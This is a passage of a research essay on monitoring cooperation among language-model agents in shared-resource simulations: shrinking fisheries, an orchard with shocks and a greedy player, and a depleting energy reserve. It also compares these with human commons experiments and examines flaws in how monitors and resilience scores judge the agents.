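For the equilibrium test, suppose one action has a payoff of 0.6 and another has a payoff of 0.4, and a shock reverses the two. A sensible agent switches to the second action. If the monitor still uses the old payoffs, it calculates an $X$ of −0.2 in every round and, with the threshold of 80 and $\lambda$ at 0.2, flags the agent after 112 rounds, even though the agent is choosing the better action. An agent that never noticed the shock would pass. If the monitor uses the new payoffs, it passes the agent that switched and flags the one that didn't. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that calculating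 the payoffs other actions would have had may require a model of the environment, and a shock is likely to make an existing model wrong.

Test-then-Punish would do more damage because the punishment lasts. Capitaine and colleagues analyse games with fixed payoffs and leave changing environments to future work, but their test is easy to apply to the lake example. Suppose the five boats had agreed to land 10 tons each in nine months out of ten and 6 tons each in the tenth, and had done exactly that for 50 months. Capacity then falls to 60, and every boat correctly lands 6 tons each month.

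For each boat, the stake is about 0.1 after the 50 good months and rises with every catch of 6 tons. It passes the threshold of 100 in the twelfth month after the fall, and the boats then stop cooperating forever, although all of them had been fishing sustainably. The batch version would trigger punishment at the end of the first full block after the fall. A boat that kept landing 10 tons in nine months out of ten would have passed both tests for as long as the fish lasted.

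The boats therefore have to recompute the standard for the new conditions. The monitor can change the target policy partway through and keep its stake, because each month's bet only has to be fair given what came before. But it has to fix the new policy before it sees the catches it will judge. If the boats choose a standard after seeing who landed what, they can pick one that clears their friends or convicts a rival, and the test's stated error rate no longer holds.

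A policy that depends on the state deals with this in advance, but only for the conditions it covers. The boats' rule for capacities of 100 and 60 gives no probabilities for a capacity of 80, or for an outbreak of disease among the fish. A formula such as "an equal share of half the stock" covers more cases than a list, but it still needs a measurement of the stock that all the boats accept. If the agreed share was too large, as the whaling quotas were, the test would clear the boats that followed it and eventually flag one that caught less to save the fish.

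## A fishery whose capacity falls

The lake with five boats comes from GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Piatti and colleagues built it in 2024 to test whether language-model agents can sustain a shared resource. Each month the agents choose their catches in private. The simulation then shows all the agents how much each one caught, and they can talk before the next month. A run succeeds if the stock lasts 12 months.

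Most models of that time failed. GPT-4o, the best of the fifteen, succeeded in 53 per cent of runs across the fishery and two similar settings, and many of the smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month. Newer agents can do better. In one example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents facing a full lake each ask for the sustainable 10 tons in the first month, though no one had proposed that amount.

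Piatti and colleagues also tested how well a cooperative group copes with a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine. A fifth then joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The success rate fell from 53 per cent (eight of 15 runs) to 33 per cent (five of 15). In one run the newcomer took a large amount in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it.

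That newcomer was selfish, but it also did not know the group's routine because it had not seen the earlier months. The test does not show which of these caused its first large catch. The excess was still easy to spot because the lake's capacity never changed.

Piatti and colleagues left two harder cases to later work, and a later version of the fishery contains both. In one, a resource suddenly shrinks. In the other, an agent will suffer serious harm unless it takes more than the norm permits, and the others must decide whether to allow an exception without inviting exploitation.

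### Three lakes

Rehm's version, GovSim-SelfGovern, adds hunger, law-making and a capacity that can fall. Every lake starts full at 100 tons. In one setting, the capacity stays at 100 tons. In the other two, it falls by up to 15 tons a month until it reaches 65 or 56 tons, then stays there for the rest of the 12 months.

The five agents each need 7 tons of fish a month, or 35 tons in total. An agent that cannot cover a shortfall from its savings starves and leaves the game permanently. A full lake can replace 50 tons a month at a capacity of 100, 32.5 at 65, and 28 at 56. The first lake has plenty to spare, the second can feed everyone only if the group saves some of the early surplus, and the third cannot feed all five agents from its harvests alone.

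Rehm ran eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, five times in each setting. Each percentage in the table comes from 40 runs. A run succeeds if it lasts 12 months and nobody starves. Agents that the group expels do not count as starved, so a run can succeed with only one agent left. In half of these runs the agents could only fish and talk, and in the other half they could also pass binding laws. Overshoot is the share of months in which the total catch exceeded half the lake's capacity.

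| Final capacity | Success without laws | Success with laws | Overshoot without laws | Overshoot with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 59.8% | 53.1% |
| 56 | 0% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 57.7% |

Almost every group failed on the shrinking lakes, with or without laws. On the stable lake, laws seem to have helped. Rehm matched each run with laws to one without. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in three only the group without laws did. If laws made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time. But Rehm made six comparisons of this kind, and Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple tests, raises the figure to 21 per cent, so the benefit of laws is plausible but unproven.

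Two changes helped more at a capacity of 56, each raising the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. One let the models reason at length before they proposed laws and voted, and the other gave the group a fund of 100 tons, which it could distribute by law. Both results would be unlikely by chance (uncorrected p-values of 0.006 and 0.002). All eleven successes with extended reasoning involved expelling members, whereas ten of the eleven with a fund kept all five members. The fund could cover a gap of 7 tons a month for 14 months, so nobody had to leave.

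GPT-5.4 Mini's results show how an unchanged habit can become destructive. On the stable lake without laws, all five of its runs succeeded, and the agents caught equal amounts, averaging exactly 7 tons each per month. At a capacity of 56, all five runs ended after seven months. The total catch in those runs is consistent with each agent continuing to catch 7 tons a month until the fish ran out.

### Seven tons at a capacity of 56

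Suppose the lake is full at 56 tons and none of the five agents has savings. If each lands 7 tons a month, they leave 21 tons after the first month, which grow to 42, and 7 tons after the second, which grow to 14. In the third month the five agents need 35 tons, but the lake holds only 14. If only four agents fish, they take 28 tons a month and the lake refills every month.

An agent needs at least 7 tons to survive, but if all five take that much, they overharvest the lake. An equal share of the sustainable catch would be 5.6 tons, so agents that kept to it would preserve the lake but all starve in the first month.

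A monitor can accurately describe the group's catch as overuse, but it would be a mistake to call each boat a defector. It is hard to see how an arrangement could require all five to starve to preserve a lake that would then feed nobody. Philosophers often express this as "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.

The group as a whole has an alternative, since the lake can support four boats indefinitely. But until the group decides who should stop fishing, no particular boat is the extra one. If the crews draw lots and the losing crew keeps fishing, it breaks the arrangement, but most people would still blame it far less than a crew that overfished for profit.

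An agent can be excused only for the part of its catch that it needs. A boat with no savings that lands 10 tons has taken 3 more than it needed, while a boat with 21 tons saved could stay in port for three months. To judge how much of a catch was needed, a monitor has to know what each boat has saved as well as what it caught. In the example above, it would report that the group took 7 tons too many but that no boat took more than it needed.

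It would also have to report whether any plan could have fed everyone. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to test whether sustaining use is still feasible. The answer can depend on when the calculation starts. While the capacity is 100, the lake can replace 15 tons a month more than the five agents need, and they could store some of that surplus. If they waste it instead, they may have no choice by the eighth month, but they are partly responsible for that.

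Rehm's overshoot measure was designed to compare groups, and it would be a poor guide to blame even for the group as a whole. It flags any catch above half the lake's current capacity, which can include harmless catches and miss ruinous ones. When the capacity is about to fall from 100 to 85 tons, the boats can land 57.5 tons and still find a full lake the next month, because the remaining 42.5 tons double to 85. The measure flags that catch because it exceeds 50 tons. If the stock is down to 20 tons at a capacity of 56, the boats can take every fish without being flagged, because the threshold is 28 tons. With the fund, groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents kept all five members alive in all five runs, yet they overshot in 48 per cent of months.

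The original GovSim measure flags an agent only if that agent alone takes more than the whole group could sustainably take, which at a capacity of 56 means more than 28 tons. Five boats landing 7 tons each would empty the lake without being flagged. In Rehm's runs, the measure never flagged more than about 1 per cent of catches, even in conditions where the group overshot in more than half of all months.

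### Laws written as code

After each harvest, Rehm's agents discuss what to do, and each may propose a law in the form of a short Python program. Software tests each program on a copy of the game and returns faulty ones for up to two rounds of repair. The agents then vote, and a law that wins a majority runs every month until they repeal or amend it. Laws can limit catches, penalise excess, move savings between agents and the common fund, and expel members.

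A law like this can give a monitor a standard that moves with the shock, because the program can recompute each agent's limit every month from the current state. Suppose the group sets agent $i$'s limit at

$$\ell_i = \max\left(\frac{C}{2n},\ 7 - A_i\right),$$

where $C$ is the capacity, $n$ the number of agents and $A_i$ the agent's savings. The first term is an equal share of what a full lake can replace. The second is what the agent needs after using its savings. For five agents without savings, the limit is 10 tons at a capacity of 100 and 7 tons at 65 or 56.

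Rehm's software enforces something like the second term by rejecting any law that sets an agent's limit below what the agent needs after savings. At a capacity of 56, five agents with no savings are therefore always allowed to land 35 tons, 7 more than the lake can replace. A monitor that checked only for illegal catches would find none while the lake emptied. If one agent leaves, an equal share for the other four is exactly 7 tons each, which they can lawfully catch without depleting the lake. Catch limits alone therefore could not have saved this group, which also needed savings, a fund, or fewer members.

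Some agents wrote laws that took this into account. One by Claude Sonnet 4.5 took effect only when the stock fell below 60 per cent of capacity. It then limited the group to the number of agents that half the capacity could feed, which is seven at a capacity of 100 and four at 56, and expelled the rest. The group passed it by three votes to two while the stock was still above the threshold. The law expelled an agent the next month, and the run reached the end without starvation. The law was meant to expel the newest members first, but all the agents had started together, so that test could not distinguish between them.

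A rule that adjusts to conditions can still give the wrong result. A law proposed by Qwen 3.5 Flash divided the whole stock by 7 instead of half of it. With 56 tons in the lake, it would have allowed eight agents and so expelled nobody. A law proposed by a GPT-5.4 model used half the stock, but it ranked the agents by their last catch and would have expelled those with the smallest catches first, even though they had held back the most.

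Another law failed only when the group needed it. Mistral Small 4 wrote a program to top up poor agents from the common fund, but the program didn't deduct the payments from the fund. The software's test missed the error because no agent was poor enough that day to trigger a payment. Whenever a payment did fall due, the software cancelled it for creating resources from nothing. Testing the law on several imagined lakes, including one with agents poor enough to be paid, would probably have exposed the error.

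*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for strategies written as code. Developers can read and test such a strategy before using it, but it fails to adapt to conditions its rules do not cover. General norms cover more situations but are less precise. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), a language model judged fishing agents against principles such as "Sustainability First", which set no exact limit on a boat's catch.

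Even a well-written law has no effect if the group rejects it. In the main runs with laws, Rehm's agents passed 35 per cent of proposed catch limits but only 1.6 per cent of laws whose preview named an agent to be expelled. At a final capacity of 56, they voted on 118 such laws, and 91 of those would have expelled two or more agents at once, although only one had to leave when the lake was full.

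Laws that would expel someone only under some future condition passed 7.1 per cent of the time. Rehm tested whether timing made the difference by changing when one such law would take effect. Voters approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would come later. Most voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their stated reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

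This suggests that, before a shock arrives, a group should agree on a rule for who must give way, while nobody knows whom it will affect. But some voters may have approved a removal they would have refused had they known they would be the one removed. When Rehm added a line naming the future victim, approval of the delayed law fell to 14 per cent among the voters it named, but only to 51 per cent among the rest.

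### When restraint is the mistake

A monitor that checks only for overuse can also miss deaths caused by too much caution. On Rehm's stable lake without laws, groups of Mistral Large 3 agents never took more than half the capacity, so the lake refilled every month. But on average fewer than two of the five agents survived to the end, and the others starved because they caught too little.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, found that the right amount of restraint depends on how fast the fish grow back. Their agents were villagers who had to eat a fixed amount each day and died if their wealth fell below zero. Nobody told them how the stock regrew or how their effort would affect later catches. They could punish one another, see how others were doing, and vote each round on a shared norm written in ordinary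 language. Some started with an altruistic principle, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with a selfish one, such as taking as much as possible before others did.

The researchers used a poor lake with a fish growth rate of 0.2 and a rich one with a rate of 0.6. They ran each combination ten times for up to 50 rounds and stopped a run when the fish ran out or the first villager starved. On the poor lake, groups of larger models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 lasted longer if they began as altruists, while groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting principle. On the rich lake, groups of smaller models often lasted longer if they began selfish, because altruists sometimes fished too little and starved.

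An observer who had learned on the poor lake that light fishing was cooperative would therefore misjudge villagers on the rich one. The observer would also have to consider which model was used, because on the rich lake that choice explained about 28 per cent of the variation in survival time, while the mix of altruists and selfish agents explained about 2 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which ones helped groups last. Groups that could vote on a norm but could not see each other's results lasted 27 rounds on average. Groups that could see results but had no shared norm lasted fewer than 18, barely longer than groups with neither. The researchers suspect that agents without a norm copied whoever was doing best at the time, and the most successful villager on a shared lake may well be overfishing. A monitor that uses the most successful agents as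 its baseline could therefore treat overfishing as normal.

The growth rate stayed the same throughout each run, so these groups never faced a sudden shock. Their norms still changed as the villagers learned about the lake. In one set of examples from the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 agents began with a norm of full effort and had cut it to 60 per cent by round 10. A monitor that still used the first norm would have flagged the lower effort as slacking and passed a villager who kept fishing at full effort.

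The norm at round 10 also let villagers depart from the 60 per cent target if necessary to keep their wealth above zero. Piatti and colleagues had left open this exception for need, and the norm included no way to check who qualified. By round 50 the agents had added penalties and a levy on the better-off, and had named two villagers who should receive support first.

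## An orchard with sudden losses and one greedy player

Rehm's lake shrank, but nobody told the agents to cheat. Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer, but their lake's capacity never changed. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) combined the two problems. Its players picked apples in an orchard that sometimes suddenly lost much of its fruit, while a program among them overharvested throughout. Groups of people coped better than groups of GPT-4 agents. But each group got a single score covering both problems, so the results do not show how much damage each one did.

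### Why the last apples matter

The game is Commons Harvest, one of the multi-agent test environments in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022). Players move around a grid and earn a point for each apple they eat. The probability that an apple grows back in the same spot depends on how many other apples are within two squares of it. The last two columns of the table assume that the number of nearby apples stays the same.

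| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait | Chance of regrowth within 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2.5% | 40 steps | Over 99% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 200 steps | 71% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 steps | 22% |
| None | 0 | Never | 0 |

A sudden loss therefore changes how much restraint players need. If five apples hang close together, a player can eat one and expect it back in about 40 steps. If a shock has left only two, eating one nearly kills the tree, and the apple takes 1,000 steps on average to return.

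The 2025 study used six trees with up to 64 apples between them, and a tree disappeared for good when it lost its last apple. Each shock affected every tree that had more than one apple, removing each of its apples with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. One shock to a full orchard would leave about 45, 32 or 19 apples. Each run had one, two or three shocks, so combining the three probabilities with the three shock counts gave nine conditions. All nine included the greedy player, a program trained by reinforcement learning.

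The human players saw only the part of the orchard around them and were told to collect as many apples as possible. The GPT-4 agents received their view as text. After each run, they answered 20 questions about it and carried the resulting memories into the next run. In some human groups, players could send each other short voice messages, and in some agent groups, agents could send each other texts of up to 50 words. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failures are weak evidence about current agents.

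Every group went through the conditions in the same order, from one mild shock to three severe ones, so groups had more practice by the time they faced more shocks. A group whose score stayed level may have been unaffected by the harsher conditions, or it may have learned fast enough to offset them.

### How the resilience score works

The score compares a disrupted run with undisturbed play on four indicators: the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally the players ate, and satiation, which reflects how long players waited between apples. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, give the original definition. Let $P(t)$ be an indicator in the disrupted run and $R(t)$ its value in undisturbed play. The shock comes at time $t_d$, the indicator is at its lowest at $t_f$, and the recovery period ends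 at $t_r$. The score for one shock is

$$\rho = \frac{t_d + F\,(t_f-t_d) + G\,(t_r-t_f)}{t_r}, \qquad F = \frac{\int_{t_d}^{t_f} P\,dt}{\int_{t_d}^{t_f} R\,dt}, \qquad G = \frac{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} P\,dt}{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} R\,dt}.$$

$F$ is the share of the normal level that the group kept while things were getting worse, and $G$ is the share it kept afterwards. A score of 1 means the group did as well as in undisturbed play.

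Suppose an undisturbed orchard always has 40 apples. A shock comes at step 50 of 250, and the count is lowest at step 100. The orchard averages 20 apples between those steps and 30 afterwards, so $F$ is 0.5 and $G$ is 0.75. The score is $(50 + 0.5 \times 50 + 0.75 \times 150)/250$, or 0.75.

The 2025 paper prints a different formula. It defines $F$ and $G$ as integrals of the ratio $P/R$ over time, which already include the duration, and then multiplies them by the duration again. With this formula, the example would score 72.7, and a group unaffected by the shock would score about 100 instead of 1. The reported scores use the original scale, so this is probably a misprint and not an error in the calculations.

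The correct formula has some odd properties too. It counts the time before the shock as perfect, so a shock at step 200 that destroyed every apple would still leave an apple score of 0.8. When a run has several shocks, the 2024 method combines the first two scores as

$$\frac{\rho_1+\rho_2}{2}\,\bigl(1+\rho_2-\rho_1\bigr),$$

to reward groups that improve. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84, while a group that scores 0.8 both times gets only 0.8. In the 2024 experiments, some groups scored higher with three shocks than with two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to the reward for improvement, which means that it need not reflect a healthier orchard.

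Finally, the method takes the harmonic mean of the four indicators, which gives extra weight to low values. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.6.

### One baseline for four kinds of group

The 2024 study compared each group with its own undisturbed play. This is a poor way to compare groups, because a group that strips the orchard even in good times has little left to lose in a shock and so looks resilient. The 2025 study therefore used one baseline for every group. For each indicator, the researchers averaged five runs for each of the four kinds of group (people and GPT-4 agents, with and without communication), took the median of each average over time, and used the median of those four numbers as the baseline.

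Suppose the four medians for apples are 40, 36, 12 and 8, so the shared baseline is 24. The table shows the share of the baseline that two of the groups would keep after a shock.

| Apples before and after the shock | Share of own baseline | Share of common baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 40, then 30 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 8, then 8 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Measured against the shared baseline, the first group looks almost four times as resilient as the second, even though it lost a quarter of its apples and the second lost none. The shared baseline shows which group has the healthier orchard after a shock, but not which group the shock harmed more, because it mixes the response to the shock with how well the group usually does. Each group's score also depends on which other groups are in the study.

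### What the groups did

People scored higher than GPT-4 agents overall, and their scores stayed fairly stable as the shocks became more frequent and severe. Communication helped people only modestly. The GPT-4 agents' scores fell sharply as conditions worsened when they couldn't communicate. Communication raised their scores at every level, and they held up in several intermediate conditions, but they still did badly when shocks were both frequent and severe.

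The GPT-4 groups usually emptied the orchard before step 250, so Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues ran a harsher version with people only. It lasted four times as long, for 1,000 steps, and apples grew back more slowly. Groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in all nine conditions. Groups that could not talk also did well, apart from a drop in the condition with three mild shocks. On average, about a quarter of the apples (roughly 16) and 60 per cent of the trees (three or four) remained.

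The researchers take this as a sign that people tended to leave at least one apple on each tree. But two or three trees still died in a typical run, and the averages do not show who ate their last apples. A record of this would be valuable because shocks in the 2024 version always left at least one apple on each tree, so a tree could die only if someone ate the last one.

Most messages from both people and agents shared information about the orchard. People asked more questions, while agents more often announced their plans. Both rarely proposed a joint strategy or made an agreement. Communication seems to have helped the agents even though they made few explicit promises, so a monitor has few agreed rules to check anyone's behavior against.

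Equality fell slightly when groups could communicate. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that players were keeping the greedy program away from the apples. If so, groups scored lower for restraining the one player that was certainly overharvesting. Suppose four players eat 10 apples each, and equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Equality is then 0.87 if the program eats 20 apples and 0.85 if the players hold it to 2, so restraining the program scores slightly worse than letting it eat twice as much as each of them.

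Quirks like this could matter more if researchers train agents on such scores. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) ranks recorded runs by a measure of cooperative resilience, then uses the ranking to learn a reward for new agents. If a measure lowers a group's score for restraining an overharvester, agents trained on it may learn to tolerate one.

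### Shock, greed or both?

The 2024 study tested the two problems separately, comparing GPT-4 agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning. When apples disappeared, the trained agents generally scored higher. When two greedy programs temporarily joined the game, the GPT-4 agents scored higher in all three conditions. The trained agents kept eating at the same rate after the programs left, whereas the GPT-4 agents seemed to adjust. A single score for both problems can mislead because it could have favoured either kind of agent, depending on how severe each problem was.

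To separate the two causes, researchers would need runs with neither problem, with each one alone, and with both. The figures below are invented.

| Apples left at the end | No shocks | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| **No greedy player** | 40 | 30 |
| **Greedy player** | 28 | 10 |

Here the orchard loses 10 apples from the shocks alone, 12 from the greedy player alone, and 30 when both are present. Neither cause alone accounts for the extra 8, which could be apples that never grew back because the greedy player finished off trees that a shock had thinned.

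All nine conditions in the 2025 study correspond to the bottom right cell. The researchers do not state in the main text whether the greedy program was also present in the undisturbed runs. If it was, the baseline corresponds to 28 apples, and the comparison measures the loss of 18 that shocks cause in an orchard that already has a greedy player. Otherwise, the loss is 30 and includes the part caused by the greedy player. Even with the full set of runs, dividing the blame among the other players would require replaying a run with one player's choices changed.

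Removing the greedy player also reduces the number of players picking fruit, so a fairer comparison would replace it with a program that picks at a sustainable rate. Researchers could also give different groups the nine conditions in different orders, to separate the effects of the shocks from those of practice.

A group score also fails to distinguish restraint from incapacity. An orchard may stay full because the players hold back, or because they are too slow or too lost to reach the apples. In the 2025 study, people and GPT-4 agents had similar satiation scores, which is some evidence that the people were not simply slow pickers. Incapacity can also be mistaken for greed, since an agent that eats a tree's last apple may have misread its text map or failed to work out what would happen to the tree. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues concluded in 2024 that GPT-4 agents did not fully understand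 how their actions depleted the orchard.

Testing each agent alone in an orchard would help distinguish incompetence from defection, because the agent would have no rival to race against. If it still stripped the trees, incompetence would be a better explanation. Clear instructions would rule out the possibility that the agent had not been told how apples regrow. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a newer orchard test for language-model agents, includes the regrowth rule in the agents' instructions, along with a warning that a spot with no apples nearby never grows another. An agent that stripped a tree there might still have failed to apply the rule.

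### When people blame nature and when they blame each other

The greedy player may also have changed how the others behaved. A player who sees someone stripping a tree may start to pick faster, but might not have done so if a storm had taken the same apples. *Scarcity or abundance caused by people or the environment* (Rutte, Wilke and Messick, 1987) tested whether people respond differently to the two causes.

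*Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) describes an experiment in which each of 72 participants believed they were the fifth of six people to take points from a shared pool. They saw that the first four, who did not exist, had taken 20 points between them. Half were told the pool had started with 35 points, leaving 15, and half that it had started with 25, leaving 5. Within each half, some believed the first four had known the size of the pool, and the rest believed they had not.

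The first four took 5 points each on average. An equal share was 5.8 points in the large pool and 4.2 in the small one, so taking 5 was modest in the large pool and greedy in the small one. If the four had not known the size of the pool, taking 5 was neither modest nor greedy, and the participant could attribute the shortage or abundance to luck.

Participants took more when 15 points were left than when 5 were, and the difference was larger when luck was the cause. According to Kopelman and colleagues, people took more from a scarce pool if the others had knowingly caused the scarcity, and less from an abundant pool if the others had knowingly held back. A monitor that recorded only the points left and the points taken could not explain why people with the same number of points left behaved differently, and might misclassify a response to other people's greed as unprovoked greed.

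Blaming others can also be an excuse. During the California drought of 1976–77, a field study found that households that kept to their water allocation tended to believe the shortage was natural, while those that exceeded it tended to say people had caused it. Kopelman and colleagues caution that the belief may have led to the overuse or resulted from it.

The cause people blame also affects the remedy they want. In a 1991 laboratory study, groups learned that they had managed a shared pool badly. Among those led to believe that the task was hard, 57 per cent wanted a leader to make the harvest decisions next time, compared with 30 per cent of those led to believe that their own group's greed was to blame.

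Participants in Rutte and colleagues' experiment each chose only once, so they did not have to live with a resource they were running down themselves. In *Environmental versus Human-Induced Scarcity in the Commons*, Osés-Eraso, Udina and Viladrich-Grau (2008) had 96 students play for up to 20 rounds in groups of four. The pool started with 2,400, 1,200 or 600 points. In each round, every student divided 20 points between two projects. Each point put in the first project earned the student 2 points and took 3 from the pool, while each point put in the second earned 1 and added 0.75 to the pool. The pool stayed level if each student put 4 points in the first project.

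Students who started with a smaller pool took less from it, but four of the eight groups at each starting size still exhausted the pool before the last round. On average, students chose amounts close to 12, 8 and 6 points for the three pools, the amounts that would just empty each pool by round 20. They adapted to natural scarcity by spreading the depletion over the game, but did not reduce it to a sustainable rate.

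Students took less when the pool was low, but they took more after a round in which the group itself had drawn it down. With the level of the pool held constant, each student put roughly one to four points more into the first project after a round in which the pool fell by 100 points, depending on the statistical model. They tended to take less after a round in which the pool had grown. Osés-Eraso and colleagues conclude that people followed the group's trend when they should have counteracted it. If a monitor used the group's recent behaviour as its baseline, that baseline would shift with the same trend.

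The comparison between natural and human causes is not clean, because the natural scarcity was there from the start, with no natural losses during play, while the human-caused scarcity developed as people played. The orchard could provide a better test. Researchers could record when and where the greedy player ate each apple, then remove apples from the same places at the same steps in the orchard of another group that has no greedy player. Both groups would suffer nearly the same losses, but only the first could blame a player for them. The match would be imperfect, since the second group might already have eaten some of those apples.

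## An energy reserve judged against the best feasible use

A group that drains a shared resource may have had no choice. When the fish stock in Rehm's lake fell to 56 tons, five crews without savings could not all eat and still preserve it. To tell such a case from ordinary overuse, an observer can calculate the best result achievable under the same conditions. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) does this for a simulated energy reserve.

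The agents run four households that generate some of their own electricity. Each household has a battery, a daytime surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and a nighttime need of 10 kWh. Even if each stores its whole surplus, it is 2.75 kWh short, so the four together lack 11 kWh a night. They can cover the shortfall by drawing on a shared reserve, switching off up to 3 kWh each of non-essential demand, or buying expensive power from the grid. They can also put some of their surplus into the reserve.

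Four copies of one language model played 24 rounds, each made up of a day and a night. The researchers told each copy to keep its own supply running throughout the run. The copies could not communicate or see what the others took, and they did not know when the run would end. The researchers warned them that heavy use would lower the reserve's capacity for everyone, but did not ask them to preserve it. The copies had no agreement to break, so the study tests overuse rather than defection in the strict sense.

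### Why a half-full reserve refills fastest

Each day the reserve gains

$$r S\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

where $S$ is its level, $K$ its capacity and $r$ the refill rate. This is logistic regrowth, a standard model of fish stocks. A larger stock breeds more, but the bracket, which is the share of capacity still free, shrinks as the stock grows. The slope of the formula is $r(1-2S/K)$, which is zero when $S$ is half of $K$. Regrowth therefore peaks at half capacity, where it equals $rK/4$.

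With a capacity of 60 kWh and a refill rate of 0.611, the reserve gains 9.2 kWh when it holds 30 kWh, 6.9 kWh when it holds 15 or 45, and nothing when it is full or empty. Drawing more therefore increases the next day's inflow while the reserve stays above 30 kWh, but reduces it once the reserve is below that level, so the decline speeds up.

The researchers describe scarcity by the ratio of demand to peak regrowth,

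$$\rho = \frac{\text{total unmet demand}}{rK/4}.$$

Demand stayed at 11 kWh and the reserve started at 30 kWh, so only the refill rate changed. When the ratio of demand to peak regrowth is 0.8, there is more than enough energy. At 1.0, peak regrowth just matches demand, and at 1.1 and 1.2 the households cannot keep drawing 11 kWh without running the reserve down.

The table shows the average reserve gap over ten runs. The gap is how far the reserve was below half its capacity at the end of each night, as a fraction of that level, averaged over the 24 rounds. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half capacity, and a gap of 1 would mean it ended every night empty.

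| Ratio | Peak regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

At a ratio of 1.1, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 8 and 12, depending on the model. At 1.2, it did so between rounds 5 and 7, and 29 of the 30 runs nearly emptied the reserve.

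Very little restraint would have prevented this. At a ratio of 1.2, demand exceeds peak regrowth by 1.83 kWh, or less than half a kilowatt-hour per household, and each household had 3 kWh that it could switch off. (The true figure is slightly higher, because use wears down the reserve's capacity.)

Over the first 12 rounds at this ratio, total requests averaged 1.04 times peak regrowth for GPT, 1.11 for Grok and 1.48 for Gemini. But requests are an imperfect measure of overuse. A household that stores its whole surplus lacks only 2.75 kWh, so Gemini's agents could request more than that only by storing less. If they put the unstored surplus into the reserve and drew it back at night, their high requests depleted the reserve much less than they appear to.

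Grok's figures are easier to interpret because they almost exactly match what the study's equations give if every household stores its whole surplus, switches nothing off, and requests everything it still lacks from the reserve. Under those assumptions, early requests are 1.11 times peak regrowth, and the reserve gaps are 0.36 and 0.58 at the two levels of scarcity. Grok's agents therefore seem not to have limited their energy use or their requests at first.

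They did cut back later. Without any cuts, they would have bought about 110 kWh from the grid by the end, but they bought only 28, so they must have switched off roughly 80 kWh of demand, nearly all of it after the reserve had run low. Switching off about 0.5 kWh per household every night would have saved about 50 kWh over the whole run, and the reserve would have lasted.

### A planner and four self-interested users

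To check that a sustaining plan existed, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed what a planner serving the whole group would do. The planner sets the same three fixed fractions for all four households: how much surplus to put into the reserve, how much non-essential demand to switch off, and how much to request of the need that remains. Each kilowatt-hour bought from the grid costs 1, and each one switched off costs 0.5. The program tries the fractions in steps of 0.05 and keeps the combination with the lowest total cost, after discounting later rounds.

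The second benchmark, called open access, has each household minimise only its own cost. A household's best policy depends on what the others do, so the program looks for a Nash equilibrium. It starts with a few candidate policies, works out how each fares against the others, and finds a stable mixture of them. It then searches for a policy that would do better against that mixture, adds it to the candidates and solves again. It stops when the best new policy it can find would improve a household's result by no more than about 5 per cent.

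At a discount factor of 0.95, the reserve gap is zero under both benchmarks in every condition in the table above. The models' depletion of the reserve was therefore avoidable, and far-sighted self-interest does not explain it. Open access drains the reserve only when households give later rounds less weight.

| Open-access reserve gap at a discount factor of | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
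|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1.1 | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio 1.2 | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.326 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a small saving is worthwhile can depend heavily on patience. Suppose all four households draw freely at a ratio of 1.2, and one of them switches off an extra 0.1 kWh in round 5, at a loss of 0.05. Below the halfway level, a fuller reserve regrows more, so the saving grows to nearly 0.5 kWh by round 14, when the reserve first runs short. That household receives a quarter of it, or 0.12 kWh. Discounted to round 5, this share is worth 0.076 at a discount factor of 0.95, which justifies the saving, but 0.047 at 0.90, which is slightly too little.

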